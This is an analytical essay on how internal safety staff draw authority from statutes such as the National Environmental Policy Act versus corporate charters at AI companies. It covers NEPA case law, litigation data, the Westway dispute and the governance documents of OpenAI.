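# Statutory Mandates and Corporate Charters as Sources of Authority for Internal Safety Staff

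## What gives internal safety staff the authority to object

Internal safety staff assess the harms of their own organisation's projects. Some work in public agencies, where they study the effects of a dam or a new database before the agency commits to it. Others work at companies, including the developers of the most capable AI systems. They can usually advise against a project but cannot stop it. When a manager wants to go ahead anyway, the weight of the adviser's objection depends a good deal on what authority the adviser can cite.

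Suppose a biologist at the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds federal dams, tells a project manager that a dam study lacks a required assessment of the effects on fish. Suppose also that a researcher at an AI company tells an executive that releasing a new model would violate the company's mission. Both may be right about the danger. The biologist can cite the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 statute that requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major actions in writing, whereas the researcher would be citing the company's own mission statement.

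Neither citation settles the dispute, because the project manager can reply that the study falls under an exemption, and the executive can reply that the release serves the mission. The two cases differ if the disagreement continues, because the biologist is citing a statute and the researcher is citing a corporate charter, which have different kinds of authority.

### Layers of authority

The highest authority either of them is likely to cite is a statute, which only a legislature can change. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, orders agencies to include "a detailed statement by the responsible official" in proposals for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an official guide to the law, treats this requirement as the law's core. The statement, called an environmental impact statement, covers foreseeable effects, unavoidable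 harm and a reasonable range of alternatives. In 2023 Congress also required agencies to ensure the scientific integrity of the analysis, which relates closely to the biologist's own work.

Regulations fill in a statute's detail, and an agency can withdraw them much faster than Congress can repeal a law. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, used to issue rules for carrying out the Act, and the Corps supplemented them with its own regulation. In January 2025 a presidential order removed the basis on which the council had claimed the power to make rules, and the council repealed them effective in April. On July 3 the Army rescinded most of the Corps's civil works regulation, effective the same day, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Defense Department issued department-wide procedures instead and chose not to codify them, reasoning that the freedom to revise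 them quickly outweighed the "public-transparency virtues" of codification. Many of the old procedures survive in the new document, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' fact sheet *Implementing the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). The biologist still has the authority of the statute, which remains in force, but the procedures under it are now closer to office policy.

A company's closest equivalent to a founding law is its certificate of incorporation, which it files with a state and which sets out its purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects.

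A statement of principles gives safety staff weaker authority to object, since management can replace it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company and promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change (Altman, 2026). That promise commits the company to giving notice of changes but leaves management free to make them.

Internal policies tend to be more specific than principles, so a breach is easier to prove. One AI developer's safety framework (its written policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and how it will respond when a model reaches them) lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits the company to investigate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the developer only 25% for speak-up culture, noting that the framework doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

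A contract normally binds only its parties, but it can give legal weight to a document that had little. The operating agreement of the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI set up in 2019 put the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's published principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit" (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). A safety researcher who quoted that agreement to an executive would have been quoting terms on which investors had put in their money, though the researcher might not have been able to sue over it.

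### Three meanings of "charter"

Much of the argument about AI companies turns on a "charter", and people use the word for at least three different things.

By "charter", lawyers mean the certificate of incorporation. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* uses the word this way when it discusses OpenAI's 2015 certificate, under which the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

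The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, is a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is ordinarily a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, but OpenAI did not create such an obligation merely by publishing that sentence. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to scrutinise OpenAI's restructuring, bases its case on the plain text of the articles of incorporation (another name for the certificate) and treats the Charter as a statement of principles.

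Frazier points out, however, that case law in both states permits outside evidence in disputes over whether an entity has followed its articles, so a blog post or a published principle can help show what the articles mean. An employee who cites the OpenAI Charter may therefore be citing evidence of what a binding text means, even though the Charter itself is not binding.

Frazier proposes a third kind, a federal charter for the leading AI developers. Congress or another single authority would review and approve their corporate structures in place of state officials. Such a charter would be more like the biologist's statute than like either of OpenAI's documents.

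### Four questions to put to every mandate

The layer a duty comes from only partly determines how much it supports an adviser's objection, since a vague statute can give weaker grounds than a precise contract. It also matters what the duty requires, who owes it, who outside management can enforce it, and what the remedy is.

*What must be done?* A mandate may require an organisation to assess a danger, disclose it, or hold back, and it may require one of these without the others. Tobacco companies did research that confirmed the harm of smoking but campaigned in public to undermine the same findings, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes, so the research protected nobody outside the firms. The biologist's statute requires a written and public assessment, but it does not require the agency to pick the least harmful plan. It also exempts classes of action that the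 agency has already judged not to have significant effects. The Army's civil works programme disposes of about 10,000 actions a year through these categorical exclusions, and the biologist first has to show that the dam is not one of them. The researcher has a harder time establishing what must be done, because a mission to benefit all of humanity, as Frazier notes of OpenAI's, could cover any number of activities and structures. Either a cautious delay or a fast release could fit it.

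The duty rarely falls on the person who raises the objection. The Act assigns the detailed statement to "the responsible official" and the duty of scientific integrity to the agency, so the biologist is pointing out somebody else's obligation. A company researcher is in the same position, because the duty usually lies with the corporation or its directors. Some laws do place duties on a particular employee, who can then say "I am not allowed to sign this" instead of "you ought not to do this".

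*Who outside management can enforce it?* The enforcer needs to be outside management because the manager is the other party to the dispute. An enforcer may be a regulator, an attorney general, a party to a contract, or a member of the public with standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court). Board committees are a borderline case because they sit above the executives but inside the organisation. Their independence depends on who appoints and removes their members.

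Legal remedies differ greatly in how much they help someone trying to prevent harm. A court might halt a project, send an assessment back for more work, impose a fine, or award damages after the harm. An order to redo a dam study can come before construction begins, but a penalty for releasing a dangerous model may come after the model has been in use for months.

### Enforceable and persuasive mandates

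A mandate is enforceable if someone outside management can obtain an order or penalty for a breach. It is persuasive if citing it changes a decision even though nobody enforces it. A lawyer can often judge in advance whether a mandate is enforceable, but only managers' past decisions show whether it was persuasive.

A directive can sound official without being enforceable in court. In a 2004 order, printed beside the Act in the U.S. Code, the president told the heads of five departments and agencies to carry out environmental laws cooperatively and to report every year. Under its last section, the order created no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. An official who ignored the order would have been disobeying the president, but no outsider could have relied on it in court.

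A mandate can also be both enforceable and persuasive. If staff cite the mandate and the project manager orders the missing fish assessment because the agency's lawyers expect a lawsuit, the citation has worked without a court acting, though perhaps only because a court could have enforced the mandate. The clearest evidence of persuasion therefore comes from mandates that nobody could have enforced.

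Such mandates can still work through hiring. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, argued in Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* that a duty to study fish forces a dam-building agency full of civil engineers to employ fisheries scientists. The scientists probably care about fish, and they bring that concern into discussions that no judge will review. A company's mission may similarly attract people who take it seriously. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026 that the company's mission had "been central to our lives".

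Their letter also appeals to professional norms. They addressed it to three internal bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. They cited no statute. They argued that they had acted within the mission and "the working norms of the time", which they said included close contact with outside safety researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once. The company also said that it agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three called the stated reasons a pretext. Whoever is right, the exchange shows that norms are a weak basis for objecting, because management can answer with a written policy and the employee then has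 to prove a norm that everyone had recently taken for granted.

Recruits, customers and politicians can put pressure on an organisation when its reputation suffers. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The signatories could not compel their employers to act, but they could damage the reputation of a company that seemed indifferent.

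Threatening to resign can give safety staff leverage because the company could lose a skilled employee and face public criticism. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 and gave dire public warnings about AI, and that US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules. But employees who resign can no longer object to later decisions from inside the company, and the threat has little force with a manager who would be glad to see them go.

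Interviews with staff who work on AI ethics and "responsible AI" (the corporate term for fairness, safety and related work) suggest that persuasion can be weak without formal powers. The interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) relied on personal skill to build support, and they wanted leaders to make reviews compulsory and to let them require changes before a launch. Those in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, and worried that their teams would not survive a downturn. At an organisation described in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), most practitioners ignored the assessment templates despite a supportive governance team, and one developer said she would use them only if they were mandatory. These are largely the staff's own accounts, and product managers might describe events differently.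 Still, the accounts are consistent with a much wider review of 161 empirical studies, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which found that the work had become more professional but that organisational support was uneven.

### Why agencies and companies are hard to compare

The biologist and the researcher have different employers as well as different mandates. If one objects more successfully than the other, the reason could be the employer rather than the statute or the charter.

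The same law can affect employers differently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. They expected public bodies to comply less, for reasons unrelated to the wording of either law. Public managers need political support to spend money on compliance, whereas firms can often pass the cost on to customers. Penalties also deter public agencies less, because fines fall on the public the regulator is meant to serve, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot credibly threaten to shut down the Navy.

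The data fitted the theory. Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the air rules, and public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a summary of the study. Regulators were also less likely to penalise the public bodies. These findings do not show that a statute which works inside an agency would work even better inside a company, because they concern pollution and water standards with an outside regulator, and the study did not look at advisers citing an assessment duty to their own managers. The National Environmental Policy Act cannot be used to test this either, since its assessment duty falls on federal agencies and has no private counterpart for comparison.

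Government and company staff also have different channels for objecting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes formal procedures at the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department for employees who disagree with policy. Fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them. Companies also face more competitive pressure, since a company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, while the Army Corps of Engineers does not risk losing a dam project to another builder.

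The Act requires agencies to publish their impact statements along with comments from other agencies, so researchers can trace at least some objections. Inside an AI company, an objection that succeeds quietly may leave no public record, and the known cases tend to be dismissals, resignations and open letters. This may make company charters look weaker than they are. The review by Deng and colleagues cannot correct for this because it excluded studies confined to the public sector.

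Separating the effect of a statutory mandate from the effect of the employer requires comparing cases in which only one of them differs. Comparing two departments under the same statute shows how much the host organisation matters. Studying company employees whose duties are set by law shows what a statutory mandate can do under commercial pressure. Examples include engineers who certify aircraft for a regulator while on the manufacturer's payroll, and the data protection officers whom European law requires some firms to appoint.

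## How courts made the National Environmental Policy Act enforceable, and where they stopped

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, states a policy in Section 101 and sets procedures in Section 102. Section 101 gives the federal government a continuing responsibility to use "all practicable means", consistent with other essential considerations of national policy, to reach six broad goals, such as acting as trustee of the environment for later generations. Agencies must follow the procedures in Section 102 "to the fullest extent possible".

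An objector can do little with section 101 alone. In *Is That All?*, an environmental lawyer's review of the Act's first thirty years, Houck (2001) argued that a law has to be precise enough for a judge to tell when someone has broken it. A ban on building highways through public parks is precise enough, because anyone can check a road's route. Section 101's goal of attaining "the widest range of beneficial uses of the environment" is not, because it could be used to justify damming the Colorado River for electricity, leaving the river alone for rafters, or removing an existing dam.

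At a 1969 hearing, before Congress passed the bill, Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who helped the Senate shape it, urged senators to give the policy "an action-forcing, operational aspect". Senator Henry Jackson, the committee's chairman, agreed that unless departments had to follow some procedure, "these lofty declarations are nothing more than that". His first example was the Atomic Energy Commission. He thought it should have to make an environmental finding before it licensed a nuclear plant. According to Houck, Caldwell later disclosed that he had staged the exchange with Jackson and the committee's counsel.

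The main action-forcing provision is section 102(2)(C), which requires the environmental impact statement. The original text required the statement to cover the proposal's environmental effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the relationship between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The responsible official must first consult other agencies with relevant expertise. The statement and those agencies' comments then go to the president, the Council on Environmental Quality and the public, and they accompany the proposal through the agency's own reviews.

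Historically, 1 percent or fewer of the actions subject to the Act have needed a full impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). About 4 percent get an environmental assessment, a shorter document in which the agency works out whether significant effects are likely. The rest fall under categorical exclusions.

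### How outsiders sue

The Act gives the public no general right to sue over any of this. Outsiders instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. Suppose the Army Corps of Engineers approves the biologist's dam without assessing its effects on fish, and a local angling club wants to stop the dam.

The club has to wait for a final decision, because courts will not normally review a draft impact statement. It also needs standing, which it could probably show if its members fish that river and the dam would ruin the fishing. It then files in a federal district court, where a judge decides the case without a jury.

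The judge relies on the agency's own record of the decision instead of holding a new inquiry into fish, and normally accepts the agency's findings of fact. The club has to show that the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", or otherwise broke the law. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The biologist's work can therefore matter in a suit the biologist has no part in. If the record contains a staff warning about fish and no answer to it, the club has a much better case.

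A judge who rules for the club can send the decision back for more work, set it aside, or order the agency to stop. The Congressional Research Service describes setting aside as the ordinary remedy. Orders to stop are less common because the judge must also weigh the seriousness of the harm, the interests on each side, and the public interest. Whichever remedy the judge chooses, the Corps can still study the fish, publish its findings and approve the same dam again.

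### Calvert Cliffs

In 1971 a federal appeals court had to decide how strictly to read section 102, in a case against the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency Jackson had named. Before the Act, the Commission had maintained that it had no authority to consider any environmental harm from nuclear plants except radiation, and another appeals court had agreed. In December 1970 the Commission adopted rules for complying with the Act, under which its staff would write a detailed statement on each plant. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, objected that the rest of the agency had too little to do with that statement.

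The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first interpreted the Act in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). It agreed with the petitioners on four points.

The Commission's hearing boards, which reviewed the staff's recommendations on permits and licences, could disregard environmental issues unless someone at the hearing raised them. The staff's statement would accompany the application, as section 102 required, but the boards did not have to read it. The judges wrote that this interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act", whose duties applied to whole agencies, "not only to their professional staffs". They required the boards to examine the statement and weigh the environmental costs themselves, even when nobody objected. They thought it unrealistic to assume that an outsider with enough information, energy and money would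 always come forward to challenge a bad recommendation.

The rules also barred environmental issues other than radiation from any hearing announced before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect. The Commission said it needed an orderly transition and that the country faced a power crisis. The court accepted that urgency might justify a strict time limit in a particular case but rejected a blanket ban.

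The Commission proposed to treat an issue such as water pollution as closed if another agency certified that a plant met its standards. The court objected that a certificate shows only that the damage falls below a legal limit. Damage below the limit could still outweigh a plant's benefits, and only the agency approving the plant could compare the two.

The remaining rule applied to plants like Calvert Cliffs, which had received a construction permit before the Act required any assessment. The Commission would collect environmental reports on them but would not consider changing their design until the owners applied for operating licences. By then the plants would be complete and alterations might cost too much. The court told the Commission to consider alterations earlier, and to consider temporarily halting construction.

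The judges in Calvert Cliffs sent the rules back for rewriting and did not order the plant to close. Resources (1971) reported that the Commission now had to determine a broad range of "conventional" environmental consequences for every plant seeking a permit or licence. The judges reached this result by reading section 101 of the Act as flexible and section 102 as strict, and they refused to accept administrative difficulty, delay or cost as an excuse for skipping a procedure. After the ruling, an agency could not lawfully ask its staff for an assessment and then leave it unread.

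### What the Supreme Court would not enforce

The D.C. Circuit had suggested that a judge could also overturn a decision on its merits if the agency clearly gave too little weight to environmental values. The Supreme Court almost entirely ruled this out in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980). An appeals court had struck down the Department of Housing and Urban Development's approval of low-income housing in Manhattan, and the Supreme Court reversed. It held that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a court cannot require it to rank them above its other concerns. Houck thought the housing decision dubious but understood the Court's difficulty, since no judge has a standard for deciding whether an agency has been a good enough trustee for later generations.

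*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. An appeals court had faulted the agency for granting the permit without a complete plan to limit the damage. The Supreme Court held that an impact statement must discuss ways of limiting harm, but that the Act does not require the agency to adopt any of them, because Congress had prescribed only a procedure. The Act, the Court wrote, "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The justices accepted that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd were lost. They still expected the procedure to influence decisions, because both the agency and the public would have the information.

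*Strycker's Bay* and *Robertson* limited what a court could demand after a proper assessment, and *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gave agencies more control over the assessment itself. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved about 85 miles of new track in Utah, mainly to carry waxy crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Board did not examine in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining elsewhere in its impact statement. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit set aside part of the approval, reasoning that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production and that the Board could have refused permission if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

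All eight participating justices voted to reverse, but for different reasons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, treated drilling and refining as separate projects. He wrote that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project at hand, even if it can foresee that other projects will follow. He also argued that courts should leave alone an agency's decisions about how much to study, and in what detail, if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", because agencies understand the relevant facts and policy better than judges do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues gave a narrower reason. They said the Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of the freight it would carry, so studying the oil's effects could not have changed its decision.

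The ruling may also weaken the remedy. According to *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the Court recognised that an agency sometimes has to redo its analysis while the approval stays in force.

After *Seven County*, the biologist at the Corps could still argue that a dam study is unlawful if it omits fish. The biologist would find it much harder to argue that the study must also cover a separate irrigation scheme that the dam would make possible, because the project manager could answer that the agency decides where the study ends, and a court would probably agree.

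### How often agencies win

Agencies win most of these suits. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reviews the 32 substantive decisions that federal appeals courts issued in 2025. Of the 31 included in its statistics, agencies won 22 outright (71 percent), lost 3 and had mixed results in 6. The paper puts their success rate at 92 percent for decisions after *Seven County*. In a later talk, Danko (2026) reported that agencies had won every federal appeal decided so far that year. The government has won all 18 of its NEPA cases in the Supreme Court.

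The 2025 count leaves out the district courts, where most suits begin and many end. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, a critical study by an environmental think tank, covers more than 1,400 cases from both district and appeals courts. In 26 percent of the rulings, judges found a legal flaw and told the agency to revise or redo its analysis. The appeals courts' figure for 2025 is similar, at 29 percent, if the mixed results count as findings against the agency.

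The cases agencies lost show which grounds an objector can still rely on. Early in 2025 an appeals court faulted an Agriculture Department wildlife programme for failing to engage with scientific uncertainty and contrary findings. Another ruled that a pipeline safety agency had not looked hard enough at public safety when it issued a rule on liquefied natural gas without a full impact statement. Both decisions came before *Seven County*. After it, the Bureau of Land Management lost part of a case because it had based its analysis on one standard and then approved a plan that departed from it without adequate explanation.

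That partial loss fits the pattern in WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of rulings. Lower courts now defer to agencies on almost every aspect of an assessment, but an agency can still lose if it breaks a specific requirement or fails to explain its reasoning in the record. An analyst who objects to a missing explanation therefore has stronger legal support than one who objects to a poor choice.

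Even a successful suit may not stop a project. Danko and colleagues found that the courts left the agency's action in place in all three of the 2025 appeals that dealt with the choice of remedy. In one, judges sent approvals for gas projects back to the agency but declined to cancel them, partly to avoid disrupting the projects.

The Supreme Court may narrow access to the courts further. In March 2026 it agreed to hear a case that the Air Force had lost in the appeals court, about its application to renew a hazardous-waste permit, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Poised to Revisit NEPA and RCRA*. The justices will consider whether filing such an application is a final action that outsiders can challenge, and whether the Act applies to it.

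### Changes since 2023

Congress amended the Act in 2023 to make reviews shorter and faster. Impact statements now generally have a limit of 150 to 300 pages and a deadline of two years, while environmental assessments have a limit of 75 pages and a deadline of one year. Agencies can extend the deadlines in consultation with the applicant.

The amendments also added a right to sue to the Act itself, but only for a project's sponsor when an agency misses a deadline. In an early case, the mining company Signal Peak Energy sued in 2024 over the review of a mine expansion in Montana. The judge found the claim premature because the government might still meet the deadline or extend it. The judge also refused to let conservation groups join the case because Congress did not appear to have meant the provision for them. People who want a fuller assessment still have to sue under the Administrative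 Procedure Act.

In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality repealed rules that had covered the whole government since 1978. A few months earlier, in November 2024, a D.C. Circuit panel had questioned whether the council ever had the power to bind other agencies. The council asked each agency to write or revise its own procedures within twelve months, and opponents can challenge the new procedures in court.

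A larger change came on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) described a fight between unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other. The law weakens several major environmental and historic preservation laws to speed up both clean energy and fossil fuel projects, according to *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (Treisman, 2026). *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reported that while the Senate was still considering the bill, critics warned that shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm. All the rulings described above predate the law, so they are a less certain guide to future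 suits.

### The argument about delay

Critics of the Act say it delays useful projects, including some that would help the environment. The Breakthrough Institute cites the Smokey Project, a 2012 Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce wildfire risk. An environmental group sued in 2013, arguing that the agency had not adequately considered the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge agreed and halted the work. The Forest Service supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2019. In 2020, before the project had properly begun, the largest fire in California's history burned over the entire site. The institute admits that nobody can say how much the delay contributed to the fire.

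The median project in its data spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. Those figures cover only projects that were challenged, which defenders of the Act say are rare. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that only one in 450 decisions under the Act led to a lawsuit, and that the rate fell over the thirteen years they studied. They also found that agencies that spent longer preparing an impact statement were less likely to face a challenge to it. Some of what critics count as delay may therefore prevent lawsuits, although the correlation does not prove it.

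Defenders have also questioned the critics' samples. Legal Planet argued that studying only a subset of cases can be misleading, because some kinds of dispute may be more likely to settle early in district court. The Breakthrough Institute's larger study partly addresses this objection by including district court cases, but the objection also applies to the 2025 count of appeals.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The figure of one in 450 includes many routine actions that no one is likely to challenge. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study of renewable energy, found that nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed full impact statements ended up in court. The suits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and seriously delayed six more. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, full impact statements account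 for 1 percent of reviews but 37 percent of district court rulings. Managers therefore have much more reason to fear a lawsuit when planning a dam than when planning a routine repair.

Kranz and Perls (2025), in an analysis published by Harvard's environmental law programme, warned that agencies that rely on *Seven County* to shorten their assessments, especially public comment, could provoke more litigation and take longer overall.

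The complaint about paperwork is harder to settle with numbers, and the Act's defenders partly agree with it. In *Making the Connection* (2010), Boling, then a lawyer at the Council on Environmental Quality, credited the Act with giving environmental programmes and goals to departments that had never considered the environment part of their mission. But Houck reports that three decades after the hearing, Caldwell believed that lawyers had taken over the statute and that agencies had concentrated on producing impact statements while ignoring the policy in section 101.

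## How analysts in the Army Corps and the Forest Service used the Act

A court can order an agency to rewrite an impact statement, but the agency's own staff are best placed to change the project, and they often work on it for years before anyone sues. In *The National Environmental Policy Act*, a 2010 review of the law's record, Mandelker reports that most of the many studies of the Act's influence on agencies have found a moderately positive effect. Mandelker considers Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), an early study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the most careful of them.

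Neither agency was easy to win over. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains that the Corps had a reputation for favouring construction and disliking environmental concerns, and that some observers accused the Forest Service of putting timber ahead of its other goals. Taylor examined how the two agencies handled environmental information in the years after the Act took effect, including how much independence their analysts had and what made managers respond to them.

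A study of two organisations can show how analysts gained influence, but it cannot measure how much of the change came from the Act. The law covered every federal agency from the same day, so nobody could compare the Corps with a similar agency that was exempt.

### How specialists gained influence

The agencies began by hiring specialists, since engineers and foresters could not assess the effects on wildlife by themselves. Taylor found that the number of environmental specialists rose in both agencies and that the Act accelerated the rise. Taylor considered this the statement process's greatest success, because it brought in a group of employees who favoured a "precarious" value, meaning a goal that the rest of the organisation had little reason to protect.

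Those specialists still needed managers to listen, and the courts gave managers a reason to. Suppose the biologist at the Corps wants to stop dredging during the spawning season. The biologist may be able to persuade the project manager, even one who doesn't care about fish, by pointing out that the draft statement omits the spawning season, that the agency's own files contain a survey describing it, and that a judge would have both documents.

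The manager then weighs changing the dredging schedule against facing a lawsuit, and may well change the schedule. The manager would be much less likely to agree to abandon the dam, since that would defeat the purpose of the project. Taylor found that the process tended to produce environmental benefits where they had "the least effect on the achievement of other project goals". Biber similarly concluded from the wider literature that the Act worked well at getting agencies to make small changes to decisions they had already made, but less well at changing their plans and priorities.

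The effect of the biologist's warning also depends on whether outsiders such as the angling club can sue. The club probably can't afford its own survey of the river, so it relies on what the agency's specialists have written, though it never has to meet them. Mandelker, summarizing Taylor, describes these internal and external pressures as interdependent and names the analysts' autonomy and influence as another condition for success.

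Richard Andrews's research on the Corps's early response to the Act supports the point about outsiders. He found that the agency rarely made significant changes to existing projects without pressure from outside the federal government. Other agencies were a poor substitute. They had a right to comment on impact statements, but Taylor found the Environmental Protection Agency reluctant to criticise the statements directly and harshly.

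The analysts' autonomy depended partly on their place within the agency. In a 1979 book on the Corps that Biber cites, Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber found that its environmental units were often separate from the people who set priorities. An agency that hired consultants to write its environmental impact statements might not even gain staff with a different outlook. *Structure and Process* (Shapiro, 2017), based on interviews with 16 practitioners of environmental assessment and 16 of cost-benefit analysis, suggests that analysts' place within an agency still affects how they conduct their analyses.

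### Westway, 1974 to 1985

Westway was a plan for a highway along the west side of Manhattan, partly on new land in the Hudson River. Unlike projects the Corps builds itself, Westway required the Corps to decide whether New York State could fill in part of the river. The specialists who objected worked mainly for other federal agencies, but the dispute left an unusually full record of what happened to their objections.

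The draft impact statement appeared in April 1974. It favoured a six-lane road and a two-lane busway sunk into 243 acres of landfill, according to a history by the Federal Highway Administration, the agency that was to fund the road. The draft's account of the river relied on a 1973 survey that had found few species of fish, as an appeals court later recounted in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1983).

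Reviewers criticised the draft, but the final statement in 1977 still called the area a "biological wasteland". Later that year the state applied to the Corps for a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service objected. A new fisheries study then found evidence that young striped bass, a valuable Atlantic species, spent the winter in the part of the river that the state wanted to fill.

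The Corps issued the permit anyway on March 13, 1981, without preparing a new impact statement. At that point the specialists had relied on the Act's consultation process and lost. The permit date comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *Sierra Club v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, the last appeal in the dispute.

Environmental groups took the case to court, where the fish data became their best evidence. On March 31, 1982, a federal judge in Manhattan stopped the landfill because the Corps had not considered its effect on the striped bass, according to the summary of *Action for Rational Transit v. West Side Highway Project* (1982). Three months later, in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1982), the same judge examined the three agencies' objections and the later fisheries study. The judge found that the highway agency had wilfully failed to issue a supplementary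 statement after receiving the new data and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, had colluded with the Corps to avoid writing one.

The appeals court largely agreed in 1983. It added that judges may doubt an impact statement's conclusions if the agency has ignored the conflicting views of other agencies with relevant expertise. This gave specialists' objections some legal weight even when the deciding agency rejected them.

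In a 1984 draft supplement, the Corps found that the landfill would significantly harm the fish, but it reversed that finding in the final version that November, according to LexPlug's *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, a summary for law students. The Corps then approved the landfill a second time. After another trial, the judge ruled against the Corps on August 7, 1985, in *Sierra Club v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1985). On September 11, the appeals court held in *Sierra Club v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1985) that the supplement was inadequate and the permit arbitrary. New York gave up the $2 billion project later that month.

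The biologists never persuaded the Corps, but their data and objections were on file when outsiders sued. Without the lawsuit, their defeat in 1981 would probably have been final. The episode also shows why managers fear such suits. Eleven years after the first draft, the road was no closer to completion.

Specialists inside an agency sometimes played a larger part. Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* examines the Orme Dam, which the Bureau of Reclamation, another federal dam builder, wanted to build where two rivers meet in central Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded wildlife habitat, archaeological sites and the ancestral home of the Yavapai people. In the 1970s, older engineers at the Bureau were committed to the dam, while younger colleagues wanted to choose among the options by formal analysis. The Yavapai fought the dam from outside the agency, and the Bureau never built it.

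An analyst who objected to a project at the Soil Conservation Service could cite the same statute as one at the Corps but had less chance of influencing the agency. The Service was an Agriculture Department agency whose projects included straightening and deepening streams. Soon after 1970, environmental groups accused it of failing to comply fully with the Act. Biber, drawing on Andrews, reports that members of Congress and local farm organisations protected it politically. Cortner (1976), in *A Case Analysis of Policy Implementation*, reports that Andrews found the Corps more responsive at first, partly because it was larger, more autonomous and better able to absorb the cost of studies.

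### Redesigning a project to avoid a full statement

Westway is also unrepresentative in having a full impact statement, which very few projects have. Much of the Act's effect may therefore come from what agencies do to avoid writing one.

The law professor Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002) that the full statement had become an accidental "penalty default", a requirement so burdensome that people change their behaviour to escape it. Suppose a draft assessment shows that the access road for a dam would bury a spawning stream. That is a significant effect, so the Corps would have to write a full statement. If the manager moves the road, the expected harm may no longer be significant, and the Corps can then issue a finding of no significant impact and go ahead. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding, because it depends on measures to reduce the harm.

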